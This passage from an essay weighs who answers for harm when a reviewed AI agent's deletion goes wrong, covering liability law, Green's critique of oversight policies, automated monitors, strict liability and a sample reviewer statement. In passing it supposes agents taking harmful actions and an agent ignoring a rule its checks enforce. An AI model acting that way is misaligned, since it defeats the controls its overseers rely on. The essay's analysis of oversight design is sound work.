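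But the directive covers only some losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, though not for property or data that they use only for work. Companies can't claim, and a purely financial loss is not enough. The directive would therefore not help the furniture shop, which lost business data, or its customers, whose refunds were late. It is also aimed at manufacturers, so claims against a company that only uses a defective agent would usually fall under other rules.

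None of this determines what happens to the reviewer at work. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, while the safety driver lost her job and was convicted of a crime. In some professions, reviewers can also lose their licence. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. Vanderbilt settled with the family and faced no criminal charges. It dismissed Vaught, the state nursing board revoked her licence, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide.

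Vaught had missed warnings and accepted responsibility for the mistake, so someone in her position could have caught it. Her case still shows how little a settlement may do for the employee, because an insurer's payment to the family doesn't restore the nurse's licence.

### Make the institution justify the system first

Suppose neither the reviewer's screen nor the log mentioned the refunds program, as in the original story, and no reviewer would have caught the problem. Somebody still has to explain the failure, pay for it and change the process.

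Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would put the burden on the institution before it uses the system. Green surveyed 41 policies, from national laws to manuals for tools that predict reoffending. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The rest take other approaches, such as calling for "meaningful" human review.

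Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works, and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. In Green's view, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto "lower-level human operators". This resembles the claim that reviewers are scapegoats, although Green wrote about judges, police officers and welfare officials rather than people who approve AI agents' commands.

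Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding human oversight would not make it acceptable. If the algorithm then failed in a way no reviewer could catch, the agency would be the natural party to answer for it, because it had vouched for the algorithm and the oversight.

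At the furniture shop, this would mean showing that a reviewer with a summary and ten minutes can recognise a bad deletion. Testing reviewers with a few planted bad requests might have shown that none of them could.

The main objection is that evidence gathered in advance covers only the failures that somebody thought to test. Developers also update agents often, so a careful justification may soon describe a system that the company no longer uses. Public approval makes sense for a welfare agency, but a shop has no obvious equivalent. A regulator or a board of directors could give approval instead, but if its members didn't read the long documents they approved, more senior people would be giving another nominal sign-off.

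### Keep the reviewer and repair the job

In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, McClune (2026) argues for keeping human reviewers and improving their working conditions. McClune complains that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while workplaces penalise people who do. McClune writes that good oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". The measures that Mitchell and colleagues collected, such as rotation and the removal of speed targets, fit this approach. Once reviewers have enough time, expertise and protection, it becomes fair to hold them responsible for what they approve.

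Repairing the reviewer's job would let a careful reviewer catch some failures that no reviewer can catch now. But it wouldn't settle who should answer for the failures that remain. People may even blame the reviewer more for those if they assume that a well-equipped reviewer can catch everything.

The cost may also be substantial, since the fictional company needed 28 reviewers to give every request ten minutes. A high volume of work can undermine even jobs that consist entirely of human judgement. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A defender of this approach could fairly reply that nobody had applied it to those contractors' jobs.

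### Hand routine approval to automated checks

Other people would leave routine approvals to software and keep humans for the few decisions that need them, as Anthropic has largely done in its coding agent. They argue that boredom doesn't affect a software monitor, and that a person who approves almost everything adds little except a name in the log. This spares reviewers the blame for thousands of routine approvals, but when the monitor misses something, there may be no name in the log. Customers could then face an accountability sink, where no one can be held responsible for the failure.

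To fill this gap, Baum and colleagues propose that someone set the rules before an agent starts work, including when it must stop and ask. That person would inspect the results afterwards, revise the rules, and be answerable for what the agent did, even if they were not at fault.

Baum and colleagues also sort failures by where they arise, which can help identify who should explain them. If nobody at the furniture shop had thought to forbid deleting data that other programs use, the fault would lie in specifying the rules. If someone had written that rule but an engineer had built a check that looked only at the search code, the fault would lie in translating the rule into software. If the rule had been built correctly but the agent ignored it, the fault would lie in compliance. And if nobody looked at the week's deletions afterwards, there would also be a failure of inspection.

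This answer has a weakness, because whoever writes the rules may be no better than the reviewer at predicting a strange failure. The moral crumple zone could move from the evening-shift reviewer to a junior engineer whose name is on a configuration file. That is less likely if the role goes to someone who can spend money on better checks or withdraw the agent.

### Make the company pay regardless of fault

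Supporters of strict liability argue that a company should pay for the harm its activities cause, even if no one was at fault, because it profits from those activities and is usually best placed to reduce the risk. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost through its prices. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, so they have less reason to blame the reviewer.

Strict liability also changes what it pays a company to do. With four reviewers, the fictional company stopped at most 56% of the ten harmful actions its agents took each day. With 28 reviewers and a more sensitive monitor, it stopped 72%, which is 1.6 more a day. If a reviewer costs €200 a day, the 24 extra reviewers cost €4,800, so they are worth hiring if the average harmful action does more than

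$$\frac{4{,}800}{1.6}=3{,}000$$

euros of damage. A company that pays for all the damage has a direct reason to hire them. One that pays only when a claimant can prove carelessness may find it cheaper to keep four. (Both catch rates come from made-up assumptions about how accuracy falls with time pressure.)

The usual objection is that a company would pay for harm it had no reasonable way to prevent, which seems unfair and might discourage small firms from using agents that do more good than harm. The Product Liability Directive itself generally exempts a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Supporters reply that the victim couldn't have prevented the harm either and is less able to absorb the loss.

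It is also unclear which company should pay. The shop chose to give the agent access to its customer table, but the agent's developer may know more about how it fails. The two could divide the cost by contract, though a large developer would probably get better terms than a furniture shop.

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, removes one reason to blame the reviewer, but she could still lose her job. A company that has just paid for a failure may want to show its insurer that it has disciplined someone. Strict liability seems the best of the four answers for compensating victims of failures that nobody could catch, but it needs to be combined with a rule about what the reviewer can be held responsible for.

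### A sample statement for one reviewer

The furniture shop could have written such a rule before it opened the queue. The following statement is an illustration, not an existing standard:

1. The reviewer opens every request, reads the command and the evidence on her screen, and refuses or escalates if she cannot tell what the command would do. She answers for doing this, and explains her decisions when asked.
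2. She does not answer for harm that nothing available to her indicated, for actions that never reached her, or for delays after a refusal in good faith.
3. The software sends her at most six requests an hour and 36 a shift, and she has at least ten minutes for each. Beyond these limits her approval is void. The log then records the request as unreviewed, and the action does not run.
4. If reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the planted faults in some category, such as deletions, their approvals in that category are void until the shop has found and fixed the cause. A database engineer decides on those requests in the meantime.
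5. The head of operations answers for staffing. Anyone who runs an unreviewed action does so in their own name, and needs the head of operations' permission.
6. The head of engineering answers for the monitor, for what the approval screen leaves out, and for what the agents have permission to do.
7. The shop compensates customers in every case. It does not recover the money from the reviewer or discipline her for the outcome unless she was reckless or meant to cause harm.
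8. A void approval is no excuse for approving something that she knew to be harmful.

Under this statement, the evening-shift reviewer's approval of the column deletion would have counted if the software had kept her within the hourly limit. She would have owed the finance director an explanation, and the head of engineering would have had to say why the screen didn't list the programs that used the column.

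The limits need some protection against gaming. The software should count the requests it sends, not the ones the reviewer has finished, or she could void her approvals by rushing. The shop should also publish how many unreviewed actions managers allow, or a manager could allow hundreds a week without anyone noticing.

Evidence supports some of the statement. Research on accountability supports asking people to explain how they decided, and experience in aviation suggests that people report more when they don't expect punishment. A study by He and colleagues found that reviewers commented on a smaller share of code changes as their workload grew, which supports setting some limit on workload.

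The specific numbers don't have that support. The figure of six requests an hour assumes that a proper review takes ten minutes, and the shop should replace it with the workload at which its own reviewers start to miss more planted faults. The 70% threshold is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it should be higher where a mistake could injure someone. The argument for making two managers answer for staffing and design is a moral one, based on who had control.

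The shop could bind itself to the statement by putting it in the reviewer's contract, but that would not bind a court or a journalist. Nobody seems to have tested whether a document like this changes whom people blame. The hospital experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, since participants held the nurse just as responsible when the hospital had set up human control badly.
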